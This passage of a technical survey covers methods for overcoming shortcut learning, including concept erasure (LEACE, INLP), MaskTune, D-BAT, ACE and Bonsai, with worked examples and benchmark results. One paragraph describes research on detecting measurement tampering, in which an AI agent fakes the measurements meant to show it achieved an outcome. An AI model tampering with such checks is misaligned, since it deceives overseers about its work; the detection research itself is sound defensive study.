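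LEACE is therefore the better eraser, but it is less useful for finding several predictors, because applying it to the task label leaves no linear predictor to find. INLP's less efficient rule makes the second classifier in the Gaussian example possible.

### How far the guarantee extends

After complete linear erasure, no linear classifier can predict the erased property better than a constant guess. A soft penalty doesn't guarantee this, because a penalised model may keep a small weight on a forbidden input and still classify every example correctly. The erasure guarantee holds only for linear classifiers and only over the data set as a whole.

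The first limitation matters when we train again. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the biographies, the gender gap in recognising professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. They then refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors, and the gap rose to 0.158. One likely reason is that men and women can have the same mean overall but different means within each profession, if the differences cancel out across professions. Ravfogel and colleagues had tried to prevent this by training each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession.

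*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same distinction between erasing a property across the whole data set and erasing it within each class of the task. It also examines SPLINCE, an eraser designed to limit the loss of useful information by preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task label. SPLINCE can't help with a perfect shortcut, because it would preserve the same covariance that needs to be removed.

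The second limitation is that nonlinear classifiers can use differences between the classes other than their means. Suppose that after erasure both classes have mean 0 along some direction, but one has variance 1 and the other has variance 9. A linear classifier can only guess, but one that checks whether a value is more than 1.57 away from zero is right about 74% of the time. Fel and colleagues found that this kind of information can survive both LEACE and simple projection in an image network.

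In the GloVe experiment, a nonlinear classifier with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP. If a forbidden direction is removed from an early layer of a model, the later layers can act as the same kind of classifier. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to address this. In each round, it trains a neural network to detect the property and uses that network's gradients to choose how to move each vector. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless we know in detail how the data were generated.

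### Repeated projection in language models

Recent studies apply INLP to language models mainly to analyse or control what the models represent. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, recorded the activations of two models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on prompts with and without an instruction to adopt a persona, such as one that uses emoji. They removed one direction per round until a linear classifier could barely distinguish the two kinds of prompt. For a persona that refuses requests, this required removing 22 directions. They then scaled the combined directions up or down to strengthen or weaken the persona.

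For the emoji persona, the first direction alone strongly affected the text. Later rounds increasingly erased information about the prompt's content, which is similar to the damage that Haghighatkhah and colleagues found in word vectors. Nonlinear classifiers could still detect a persona after the removal.

Other applications need far fewer rounds. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation, three rounds or fewer were enough to reduce a linear classifier's accuracy below the chosen threshold of 10%. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses INLP as a statistical check on scores from successive versions of the language model OLMo-3. The paper removes whatever linearly predicts that a prompt is harmful, then tests whether the versions' scores still differ.

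None of these three studies retrains the language model between rounds, so they can show only what a model already represents, not what a new model would learn if the first feature were unavailable.

### Masking the regions a model used

To let a network learn something it had neglected, we can remove the feature it relied on from the input and train the whole network again. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) does this with images. It first trains a network normally and computes a heat map for each training image, showing how much each region contributed to the prediction. It then blanks out every pixel whose heat is more than two standard deviations above the image's average. Finally, it trains the same network on the masked images for one pass through the data, with a low learning rate.

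MaskTune keeps the retraining short because Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that more epochs or a higher learning rate made the network forget what it had learned before. MaskTune is meant to produce one network that uses both old and new features, whereas find-another-explanation trains a separate model for each.

One test used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut. Without group labels, MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 78.0%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%.

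The gain on Waterbirds was smaller. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues first corrected mislabelled species and removed images that contained both kinds of bird. On the corrected data, worst-group accuracy was 80.8% with ordinary training and 86.4% with MaskTune. Earlier work had reported about 60% for ordinary training on the uncorrected data, so cleaning the data may have helped more than masking did.

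Masking every image also lowers accuracy only slightly when there is no known shortcut. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.2%.

A further experiment shows why each round must inherit the earlier restrictions. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues added two coloured patches to MNIST digits, each of them a shortcut. In one version, every round added its mask to the images already masked. In the other, each round started again from the original images. The table gives accuracy on test images where the shortcuts were misleading:

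| Rounds of masking | Masks accumulate | Only the latest mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 24.7% | 28.1% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 30.7% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 24.9% |

One round of masking isn't enough, because the network can switch to the other patch. If the second mask covers only that patch, the first patch becomes available again. The network is forced to use the digit only when both patches are hidden.

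The region that a mask blanks out may itself be informative, a weakness that projections don't share. If masks cover a corner in images of one class and the centre in images of the other, the position of the blank region predicts the label. This shouldn't matter on MNIST, where the background is already black, but a black patch in a photograph is easy to detect.

Like the masks in find-another-explanation, MaskTune's masks work only if the feature occupies its own part of the image, so the method would also fail on ColoredMNIST. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues expect MaskTune to fail when, for example, a camera or medical scanner slightly changes the value of every pixel.

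## Training each new model to disagree with its predecessors

Pagliardini and colleagues compare the models' predictions instead of the inputs they use, which avoids the problem that masks have with ColoredMNIST. Their method, D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), trains the first model normally and freezes it. It then trains a second model to give the right labels on the training data but to disagree with the first model on unlabelled OOD data. If the first model uses colour, the second can't rely on colour in the same way, because the two would then agree.

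### The worst-case argument

Suppose at least one rule gives the correct labels on both the training data and the OOD data. Nobody knows which rule this is, but it must belong to the set H of all rules that fit the training data. The first model, h₁, therefore can't have a higher error on the OOD data than its disagreement with the most different rule in H:

error of h₁ on OOD data ≤ largest disagreement on OOD data between h₁ and any rule in H.

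The right-hand side compares only predictions, so it needs no OOD labels. If the rule in H that differs most from h₁ disagreed with it on 30% of the OOD images, h₁ could be wrong on at most 30% of them. D-BAT trains the second model, h₂, to be that rule. If the two models disagree on every OOD image in a two-class task, one of them must be right on at least half of those images.

Earlier research on adapting models to new domains used a similar bound, called discrepancy, which takes the maximum over all models. Pagliardini and colleagues consider only models that fit the training data, which makes the bound tighter. But gradient training may not find the most different rule, so in practice h₂ gives an estimate rather than a guarantee.

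### The agreement penalty

The second model minimises

training loss + α × average agreement with h₁ on the unlabelled data,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With two classes, the agreement on one image is

A = −log(p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)).

Here p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to class 0, and so on. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the models would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. If h₁ gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, A is 1.71 when h₂ also gives it 0.9, 0.69 when h₂ gives it 0.5, and 0.20 when h₂ gives it 0.1.

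The penalty affects h₂ only where the first model's output differs from 0.5. The earlier two-input model with weights (2, 2), for example, outputs 0.5 when its features conflict, so the sum inside the logarithm is 0.5 whatever h₂ predicts. D-BAT therefore needs a first model that relies mainly on one feature. Simplicity bias often produces such a model.

With more than two classes, D-BAT takes the class y that the new model considers most likely and treats all other classes as a single alternative. The penalty becomes

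A = −log(p₁(y)(1 − p₂(y)) + (1 − p₁(y))p₂(y)).

For a third or later model, D-BAT averages this penalty over all the earlier models, which stay frozen. Pagliardini and colleagues prefer training the models one at a time to training them together, which they found less stable.

On two-class tasks, a third model has little scope to disagree with both earlier ones. If h₁ predicts 0 and h₂ predicts 1, h₃ must agree with one of them. If both predictions are certain, the average penalty on h₃ is lowest when it outputs a probability of 0.5, so the penalty favours that output over learning a new rule.

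### Why disagreement can force the use of shape

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds the second feature in a simple case. Colour C, shape S and label Y are each 0 or 1. In training all three are always equal, so the only inputs (C, S) are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first model has learned to predict Y = C. The unlabelled data contain only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), in equal numbers.

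Since the first model is certain that (1, 0) belongs to class 1, the probability of disagreement there is just the probability that the second model gives to class 0. The same reasoning applies to (0, 1), and the average penalty is

½[−log P₂(Y = 0 | 1, 0) − log P₂(Y = 1 | 0, 1)].

It reaches its minimum of zero when the second model assigns (1, 0) to class 0 and (0, 1) to class 1. The training labels fix its other two answers:

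| Colour, shape | Source | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | labelled 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | labelled 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | unlabelled | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | unlabelled | 0 | 1 |

The second model's answer matches the shape in every row. A model that repeated the colour rule with 99% confidence would have a penalty of 4.6.

The proof requires unlabelled data that include images where the two features differ. If the unlabelled images, like the training images, contained only (0, 0) and (1, 1), a new model could disagree with the first only by getting the training labels wrong. Researchers therefore have to find data that break the correlation, but they don't have to label the data or know which feature is the shortcut.

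### Results with two models

The table gives test accuracy for the better of the two models. The unlabelled images came from the test distribution in one set of experiments and from a different distribution in the other.

| Data set | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, different unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-class ColoredMNIST | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% (ordinary: 27.1%) |
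| MNIST with Fashion-MNIST | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% (ordinary: 51.7%) |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The second data set replaces the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR with pictures of coats and dresses. Office-Home contains 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles. ColoredMNIST has a separate baseline in the last column because, for that column, Pagliardini and colleagues trained and tested only on the digits 0 to 4 and used the digits 5 to 9, in random colours, as unlabelled data.

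The gains are largest where the training data contain a perfect shortcut. On ColoredMNIST, the second model learned shape well even when the unlabelled images showed digits it would never have to classify. MNIST-CIFAR was harder, and accuracy was only eight percentage points above guessing when the unlabelled photographs showed frogs, cats and other subjects instead of cars and trucks. On Office-Home, the method made almost no difference to the performance of a single model.

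These scores depend on some labelled data from outside the training distribution. Pagliardini and colleagues picked the model with the higher accuracy on validation images. In the three artificial tasks, the shortcut was random in those images. For Camelyon17, they used labelled images from the validation hospital both to pick the model and to set α.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The best α varied from 1 down to 0.000001. Pagliardini and colleagues give two reasons. A large network can more easily disagree without learning a new feature, so it needs a weaker penalty. The penalty should also be weaker when the unlabelled data resemble the training data, because the first model may be right about most of them, and a second model that disagrees too strongly will then be wrong.

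They settled on a penalty weight of 0.0001 for Waterbirds, 0.00001 for Office-Home and 0.000001 for Camelyon17, the smallest value they tried. The Camelyon17 weight makes the 12.8-point gain hard to interpret, because the penalty can change the gradient of the model's score on an unlabelled image by at most one millionth. The training loss contributes a gradient of about 0.02 for a labelled image that the model classifies with 98% confidence.

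Some of the gain may therefore come from another effect of the unlabelled images. The Camelyon17 network is a ResNet-50, which normally has layers that rescale their inputs using running averages, and images from a new hospital could shift those averages. One could test this by training with α set to zero while still passing the unlabelled images through the network.

### Disagreeing without learning a new feature

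Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the unlabelled data from the training data is easier than learning a new feature. Suppose the images in the colour and shape example have a third property, T, which is 0 in every training image and 1 in every unlabelled image, as it might be if the unlabelled images came from a different camera. The second model can then answer with the colour when T = 0 and with the opposite of the colour when T = 1.

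The flipped colour rule fits every training label and disagrees with the first model on every unlabelled image, so its loss is zero. It gives the same answers as the shape rule on the unlabelled images, because colour and shape are always opposite there. The two rules differ only on other inputs, such as an image from the new camera with colour 1 and shape 1, where the shape rule gives 1 and the flipped colour rule gives 0. Low agreement on the unlabelled data is therefore not enough to show that the second model uses a new feature.

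Gradient penalties have a similar weakness. Teney and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that pushes classifiers' gradients to be perpendicular. Pagliardini and colleagues tested it on images that pair one handwritten digit with another. With two classifiers, it either lost accuracy or barely learned the harder feature, while D-BAT learned that feature with almost no loss of accuracy. Pagliardini and colleagues think the method struggled because perpendicular gradients can still encode the same information. They add that it might do better with more classifiers, since Teney and colleagues trained up to 96.

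### How often the features must come apart

The theorem's unlabelled data contain only mixed cases, but real data usually contain ordinary ones too. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measured how much this matters. Their spurious ratio is the share of unlabelled examples on which the shortcut gives the correct label. It is 0 in the theorem, 0.5 when the shortcut is right half the time in a two-class task, and 1 when the shortcut is always right.

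Benoit and colleagues compared D-BAT with DivDis, a 2022 method by Lee, Yao and Finn that makes two models' predictions statistically independent instead of opposite. If the predictions are independent and both models use the two classes equally, the models disagree on half the examples. For a fair comparison, Benoit and colleagues also built a version of DivDis that trains its models in sequence.

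The simplest test uses points in a square. The correct rule classifies points by whether they lie in the right half, and the shortcut by whether they lie in the lower half. All the training points lie in the upper left or lower right quarter, where the two rules agree. With a spurious ratio of 0, the second D-BAT model learns the correct rule, while sequential DivDis learns a diagonal boundary that mixes the two. With a ratio of 0.5, sequential DivDis learns the correct rule, while the second D-BAT model learns the opposite of the shortcut, so it misclassifies the training data.

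That proof assumes completely confident predictions, for which any agreement carries an infinite penalty. The colour and shape example gives a softer version. Let a share r of the unlabelled images be ordinary cases, split equally between (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the first model is certain, the second model's loss is lowest when it gives the correct class in these cases a probability of

1/(1 + αr).

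With r = 0.5 and α = 1, this is 0.67, so the model still gets the training labels right, but with little confidence. With α = 5, it is 0.29, so the model gets them wrong.

In practice, a better α didn't solve the problem. On MNIST-CIFAR, Benoit and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 30 points away from each method's best ratio. D-BAT still did best at 0 and DivDis at 0.5 when they chose the best α separately for each ratio. The effect was smaller on a version of CelebA in which gender perfectly predicts hair colour in training:

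| Spurious ratio of the unlabelled data | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

The ratio may partly explain why D-BAT did better on ColoredMNIST than on MNIST-CIFAR. With ten random colours, colour matches shape in only about 10% of the unlabelled images, while in MNIST-CIFAR a random 0 or 1 matches the photograph half the time. The ratio can't be the whole explanation, because it was also 50% for the pictures of coats and dresses, where accuracy reached 94.8%.

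### Asking for disagreement on only some examples

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, prove that D-BAT's agreement penalty has a more basic problem. If the two features agree on even one unlabelled example, some other pair of models has a lower penalty than a pair that has learned the features perfectly.

The ACE method trains two classifiers at once on a shared network and requires them to disagree on only a chosen fraction of the unlabelled examples. At each step, it finds the examples on which they are already most likely to disagree and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those examples. The other unlabelled examples don't affect the loss. If the chosen fraction is no larger than the share of examples on which the features conflict, two perfect models have zero loss.

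Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six data sets with perfect shortcuts, varying the share of conflicting examples from 10% to 100%. D-BAT did best when every example conflicted. A version of ACE that required 10% disagreement did best when 10% of examples conflicted, and a version that required 50% did best at 50% and above but poorly below that. ACE is therefore less sensitive than D-BAT to the share of conflicting examples, but its user still has to choose how much disagreement to require.

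One way to choose the fraction is to raise it until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse. This worked well on artificial data and moderately well on real images. But Daniels and colleagues set the threshold for "noticeably worse" using knowledge of the true answer, and they call it ad hoc.

They also tested the standard version of Waterbirds, in which the background matches the bird in 95% of training images:

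| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% |
| ACE, 50% disagreement | 92.8% | 70.9% |

D-BAT did much worse here than ordinary training, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues had reported a gain of 2.7 points on the same data set. D-BAT's average accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. One difference is that Pagliardini and colleagues chose their settings using labelled validation images with the same balance as the test set, while Daniels and colleagues used accuracy on held-out images like the training ones.

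The first model may also have limited D-BAT's accuracy. When Daniels and colleagues trained the first model on background labels, so that it learned the background more cleanly, D-BAT's average accuracy rose to 89.6%. This fits the (2, 2) model, which gives a second model nothing definite to disagree with.

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to language models that must detect measurement tampering. In this task, an AI agent is supposed to achieve some outcome, and several measurements indicate whether it did, but the agent can sometimes fake them. In the trusted training data, the measurements look good exactly when the outcome is good. The agent in these tests never tampers when the outcome is good, so ACE needs only one kind of disagreement, in which the measurements look good but the outcome is bad. Without using any measurements from the untrusted data, ACE came within 1% of the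 best existing method, which looks for evidence of tampering, on one of two data sets. On the other, it beat the baselines but still did worse than that method.

ACE doesn't fix the failure with the new camera. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that its classifiers can still fit the training labels while disagreeing based on an unrelated feature.

### Why disagreement alone doesn't select a good rule

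Even with suitable unlabelled data, many wrong rules disagree with the first model. For example, if two unlabelled images both belong to class 0, three models that answer (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are diverse, because any two agree on at most one image, but none gets more than one image right. Benoit and colleagues prove more generally that, for N unlabelled images in two classes, 2N − 1 models can fit the training data and agree pairwise on at most half the images, while none is more than 50% accurate on those images.

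Which rule the second model learns must therefore also depend on the network's inductive biases. In a test on CIFAR-10, Benoit and colleagues examined what kind of rule D-BAT's second model had learned. They trained two new networks with its answers as labels, from different random starts, and checked how often the two agreed on new images. The networks agreed 82% of the time, about the same as with the correct labels (83%) and far more than with random ones (63%). So D-BAT had found a rule that networks learn consistently, but it was only 60.1% accurate.

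Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general collection of images, can make the right rule easier to find. On a version of Waterbirds with a perfect shortcut, ImageNet pretraining raised D-BAT's worst-group accuracy from 25.3% to 59.1% and DivDis's from 28.9% to 81.3%. The kind of pretraining also mattered. In tests by Benoit and colleagues on two data sets, the best combination of network and pretraining beat the second best by 10 to 20 points, but no combination was best on both.

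The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a task with two shortcuts, one that a plain fully connected network tends to learn and another that ResNet-18, an image network, tends to learn. When the first shortcut was always wrong in the unlabelled data and the second was right half the time, D-BAT reached 89.2% with the plain network and 56.7% with ResNet-18. When they swapped the roles of the shortcuts, the plain network fell to 55.4% and ResNet-18 rose to 77.0%. Each network did better when the shortcut it tends to learn was always wrong in the unlabelled data.

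Training more models didn't help. On Waterbirds, the best D-BAT model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% whether Benoit and colleagues trained two, three, four or five models. Having only two classes limits how many models can disagree with one another, but that may not be the full explanation, because accuracy on Office-Home, which has 65 classes, also stayed at 62.6% from three to five models.

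### Doing without a separate unlabelled set

For a large, varied collection such as ImageNet, it is hard to identify data on which the shortcuts would fail, let alone collect them. Pagliardini and colleagues tried to make such data by slightly altering training inputs until the models disagreed. This worked for points in a plane but not for images, because a tiny, meaningless change to an image is usually enough to make two deep networks disagree.

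Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, use the hard examples in the training set instead. They train several models at once, and the weight of the disagreement penalty on each example is

loss on that example / (average loss in the batch)².

Each loss is computed from the models' combined prediction. In a batch of four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, the average is 0.5 and the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 6.8. Most of the pressure to disagree therefore falls on the example the models get wrong. Early in training, when every loss is high, all the weights are small.

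To save time, Rubinstein and colleagues apply the penalty to one random pair of models per batch and train only the last two layers of a large pretrained network. With five models, an epoch took 53 seconds, compared with 585 when they applied the penalty to every pair.

One test used ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The combined prediction of five models was 48.7% accurate, compared with 44.7% for a single ordinary model and 45.2% for a version of D-BAT trained all at once. Five ordinary models with varied training settings reached 46.5%, so more than a third of the gain over a single model required no penalty. The best of the five penalized models was no better than the best of the five ordinary ones, which suggests that the benefit came from combining the models and not from one of them learning a better rule.

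If the penalty is too strong, the models disagree about almost everything. In the setting that best detected corrupted images, five models gave five different answers to nearly every ordinary ImageNet image, and their combined accuracy was 1%.

On Waterbirds, the best of four models had a worst-group accuracy of about 83%, compared with 78.3% for D-BAT and 87.2% for DivDis, although both used a separate set for disagreement. Hard examples are useful here because 5% of the training birds appear on the wrong background, and a model that relies on the background will tend to get them wrong. If every training bird appeared on the matching background, no training image would have bird and background in conflict, so concentrating on hard examples couldn't supply the mixed cases that D-BAT needs.

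*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) trains sets of 100 networks to disagree on images from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that can produce combinations of features missing from the training data.

A simpler substitute is to damage the training images. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs each image with a probability of 30%, then trains several classifiers to label the clear images correctly and to disagree on the blurred ones. The aim is to flag unfamiliar satellite and aerial images, for which disagreement is useful in itself. Blurring is less suitable for finding new features, because a digit's colour still matches its shape afterwards, and a classifier can disagree just by detecting the blur.

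## Building one network that holds the features of every round

Find-another-explanation and D-BAT produce several models, which someone then has to choose among or combine. Rich feature construction, also called Bonsai, produces one network that contains the features from every round. Zhang and colleagues designed this network as a starting point for further training.

They wanted a better starting point because methods for avoiding shortcuts are hard to train. Many of these methods, such as IRMv1 from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use several training sets in which the shortcut has different strengths, and penalise the network for relying on anything that varies between them. In each training set, IRMv1 multiplies the network's output by a factor and penalises the squared derivative of the loss with respect to that factor. The penalty is zero when no small rescaling of the output would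 reduce the loss. The best weight for a feature is the logarithm of its odds of being right. In noisy ColoredMNIST, the best weight for colour is ln 4 = 1.39 in the training set where colour is 80% reliable and ln 9 = 2.20 in the one where it is 90% reliable. A network using shape can bring the penalty to zero in both sets at once, because the best weight for shape is ln 3 = 1.10 in both.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine such methods on this task. All nine failed at all five penalty strengths when training started from random weights, because the penalties were too strong to optimise. Some ordinary training beforehand helped, but too much of it could reduce accuracy by more than 20 points. They then started six of the methods from a network that already used shape and applied the largest penalty, but it was too weak to stop training from moving the network back towards colour.

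### Finding new features from old mistakes

Bonsai works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Split the training data into the examples it got right and the examples it got wrong.
3. Train a new network from random weights, at each step reducing the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Stop when a validation set shows overfitting.
4. Split the whole training set again, using the new network's mistakes, and add both groups to the list.
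5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then combine all the networks into one.

Step 3 is worst-group training, a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). In noisy ColoredMNIST, the first network learns colour, so the first split separates images by whether colour matches the label:

| Group | Share of training images | Accuracy of the colour rule | Accuracy of the shape rule |
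|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matches the label | 85% | 100% | 75% |
| Colour doesn't match | 15% | 0% | 75% |

A second network that reuses the colour rule gets every image in the smaller group wrong, and one that reverses the rule gets every image in the larger group wrong. Shape is equally accurate in both groups because the errors in colour and shape are independent. Worst-group training therefore favours shape, even though colour is the better predictor overall.

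The groups from earlier rounds must stay on the list. If a third round used only the split by shape, colour would match the label in 85% of the images in both groups, and the new network could rely on colour again. MaskTune had the same problem when each round kept only the latest mask.

### Testing whether a feature is new

Zhang and colleagues define a new feature by what it does to the loss. Let Φ be the features found so far, and let Cᵢ(Φ, w) be the average loss on group i of a linear classifier that uses these features with weights w. First, find the mixture of groups that is hardest for the old features:

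R = max over λ of min over w of Σ λᵢCᵢ(Φ, w),

where the mixture weights λᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. Then keep that mixture fixed and allow the features to change too. If the lowest possible loss, R′, is smaller than R, the new features contain something useful that the old ones lacked.

In the colour example, the hardest mixture gives the two groups equal weight. Colour then matches the label half the time, so a colour classifier does best by outputting 0.5, with a loss of ln 2 = 0.693. A network that uses shape and gives its answer a probability of 0.75 has a loss of 0.562, and this lower loss shows that shape is a new feature.

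Following this definition literally would require merging all the features after every round in order to find the next mixture. Zhang and colleagues avoid that with von Neumann's minimax theorem. When the features are fixed, the loss is convex in w, so the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter:

max over λ of min over w of Σ λᵢCᵢ(Φ, w) = min over w of max over i of Cᵢ(Φ, w).

The right-hand side is the lowest achievable worst-group loss, and it contains no mixture weights. In the example, a colour classifier with confidence p has a loss of −ln p on one group and −ln(1 − p) on the other. The larger loss is smallest at p = 0.5, where it is again 0.693.

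When the features can change, the two sides needn't be equal, but the worst-group loss is never smaller than R′. So if worst-group training with trainable features brings this loss below the old value of R, R′ must be below that value too, and the network has found a new feature. This lets Bonsai postpone merging until the last round.

All of this depends on the first network making mistakes, because one of the two groups is empty if it classifies every example correctly. Zhang and colleagues consider the problem solved then, since the features work perfectly in every training set and on the validation data. But colour alone predicts every training label in ten-class ColoredMNIST, as the digit does in MNIST-CIFAR. If the first network learned such a shortcut perfectly, Bonsai would stop without finding any other features.

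### How this differs from boosting

Boosting also trains models in sequence and uses the mistakes of earlier ones. In AdaBoost, its best-known form, each round increases the weight of the examples the last model got wrong until they make up half of the total weight. In the colour example, this produces the same equal mixture of the two groups as Bonsai, and a second model would again learn shape.

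AdaBoost then combines the models by a vote, giving a model with weighted error ε a weight of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε). The colour model, with an error of 15%, gets a weight of 0.87, and the shape model, with an error of 25%, gets 0.55. After two rounds, the combined model still follows colour whenever colour and shape conflict, so it is only 10% accurate on the test data, where colour is reversed. This is sensible for AdaBoost, which is designed to predict well on data like the training data. Bonsai uses the same mistakes to collect features and leaves the choice between those features to later training.

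Giving more weight to errors doesn't guarantee useful diversity either. Yunis trained language models with a boosting-style scheme that put extra weight on words or parts of words that were hard to predict. On out-of-distribution text, the ensembles were not significantly better than ordinary ones trained from different random starts.

### Distilling the rounds into one network

The last step is distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of several others. Bonsai labels every training example with the predictions of each round's network. It then trains a new network with one linear output layer per round, each trained to reproduce that round's labels. Since all the output layers use the same internal features, those features must support every round's predictions.

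The loss is the average loss on the examples that every round's network got right plus the average loss on all the others. In the colour and shape example, about 64% of the images are in the first group and 36% in the second, so the second group, where at least one rule fails, gets more weight than its share of the data.

The output layers are linear so that the shared part has to compute the features. If they were complete networks, the shared part could pass the input through unchanged, and the output layers would compute the features instead. The distillation loss could then be perfect even though the shared features were useless.

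How well the distillation works affects the final result. On Camelyon17, heavy weight regularisation during this step reduced the network's agreement with the earlier networks' labels on the training data from 99.7% to 93.9%. Average accuracy at the test hospital fell from 78.2% to 75.2%, and the standard deviation across random seeds rose from 2.6 to 7.8 points.

### What the combined features add

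Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary training and six shortcut-avoiding methods on noisy ColoredMNIST from different starting points. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training and three of the six methods. vREx penalises differences in loss between the training sets, and IGA penalises differences in gradients between them. "Frozen" means that later training could change only the output layer.

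| Later training | Random start | After ordinary training | Bonsai | Frozen Bonsai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| vREx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| IGA | 51.8% | 50.7% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Ordinary training | 27.3% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |

A network trained without colour, which Zhang and colleagues call the oracle, reached 72.1%. With frozen Bonsai features, all six methods came within four percentage points of that figure.

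For IRMv1, the gain over an ordinary start was only one point. But Zhang and colleagues chose the settings, including the number of epochs of ordinary training beforehand, by looking at test accuracy, which nobody could do in practice. This favours the ordinary start, whose results depend heavily on the number of epochs. Bonsai's main advantage here is that the methods work reliably without such careful tuning.

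Ordinary training still performed badly on the Bonsai features because colour is the better predictor in the training data. Having both features in the network doesn't determine which one the output layer will use. IRMv1 can favour shape because it compares two training sets in which colour is predictive to different degrees.

Zhang and colleagues also reversed the task by making shape a better predictor than colour in training. They used this version to test PI, a method that searches for the second-easiest feature and treats it as the reliable one. PI's accuracy fell from 70.9% on the original task to 51.0% on the reversed one, although the reversed task is easier. With frozen Bonsai features, IRMv1 reached 80.3% and vREx 84.0%. Keeping both features is therefore clearly better than assuming that the first one is always the shortcut.

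On Camelyon17, ordinary training reached 66.6% accuracy at the test hospital. Starting from two rounds of Bonsai raised this to 72.8%, and freezing the features raised it to 78.2%, better than the network from any single round. The standard deviation over five seeds fell from 9.8 points to 2.6. With the features frozen, the shortcut-avoiding methods gave no further benefit, with IRMv1 reaching 78.0% and vREx 77.9%. A third round of Bonsai reduced accuracy.

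### Extending the same network

FeAT (feature augmented training) keeps extending one network, whereas Bonsai trains a new network in every round and then another to combine them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced FeAT in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, partly because no one can check how good Bonsai's combined features are until the end. Restarting from random weights also takes a lot of compute, and the final distillation may lose useful features.

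FeAT divides the network into a shared feature extractor and an output layer. In each round it adds a new output layer, but the feature extractor continues from where it was. After the round, it splits the training data by whether the new layer was right or wrong. Round k then minimises

highest loss of the new layer on any "wrong" group + λ × Σ (loss of each old layer on its own "right" group).

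The first term makes the network learn features for examples it couldn't solve. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the old output layers working as the shared features change. The list of "wrong" groups also includes the whole training set, because no layer had solved any of it before the first round. At the end, FeAT averages all the output layers into one.

In noisy ColoredMNIST, the first output layer uses colour and is right on 85% of the images. The second must do well both on the 15% that the first gets wrong and on the whole training set. The colour rule gets all of that 15% wrong, and the reversed colour rule gets 85% of the whole set wrong, but a shape rule is right on 75% of the images in both. The first layer must still recognise colour, so the shared features have to represent both colour and shape.

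To save memory, Chen and colleagues ran their experiments with a lighter version that keeps only the latest groups and the most recent of the old output layers. On Camelyon17, this version took 101 minutes to train, compared with 215 for Bonsai and 56 for ordinary training.

### Why robust training rarely adds features

Chen and colleagues also give a theory of why methods such as IRMv1 depend so much on the features they start with. They analyse a small two-layer network whose inputs contain a reliable feature, a shortcut and noise. In ordinary training, each example increases a feature's weight if the feature agrees with the label and decreases it if it disagrees. As in the earlier two-input model, the size of the change is proportional to the gap between output and label.

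At the start, this gap is about ½ for every example. With the proportions from noisy ColoredMNIST, the average push is ½ × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25 for shape and ½ × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.35 for colour, so the network learns both but learns colour faster. Chen and colleagues prove that when the shortcut predicts better than the reliable feature, the shortcut's weight grows more at every step.

The weights in a linear model of this kind eventually settle at the log-odds, 1.10 for shape and 1.73 for colour. The model has learned shape, but colour determines its answer whenever the two conflict. These weights are twice those in the AdaBoost example, so both methods give colour the same relative influence.

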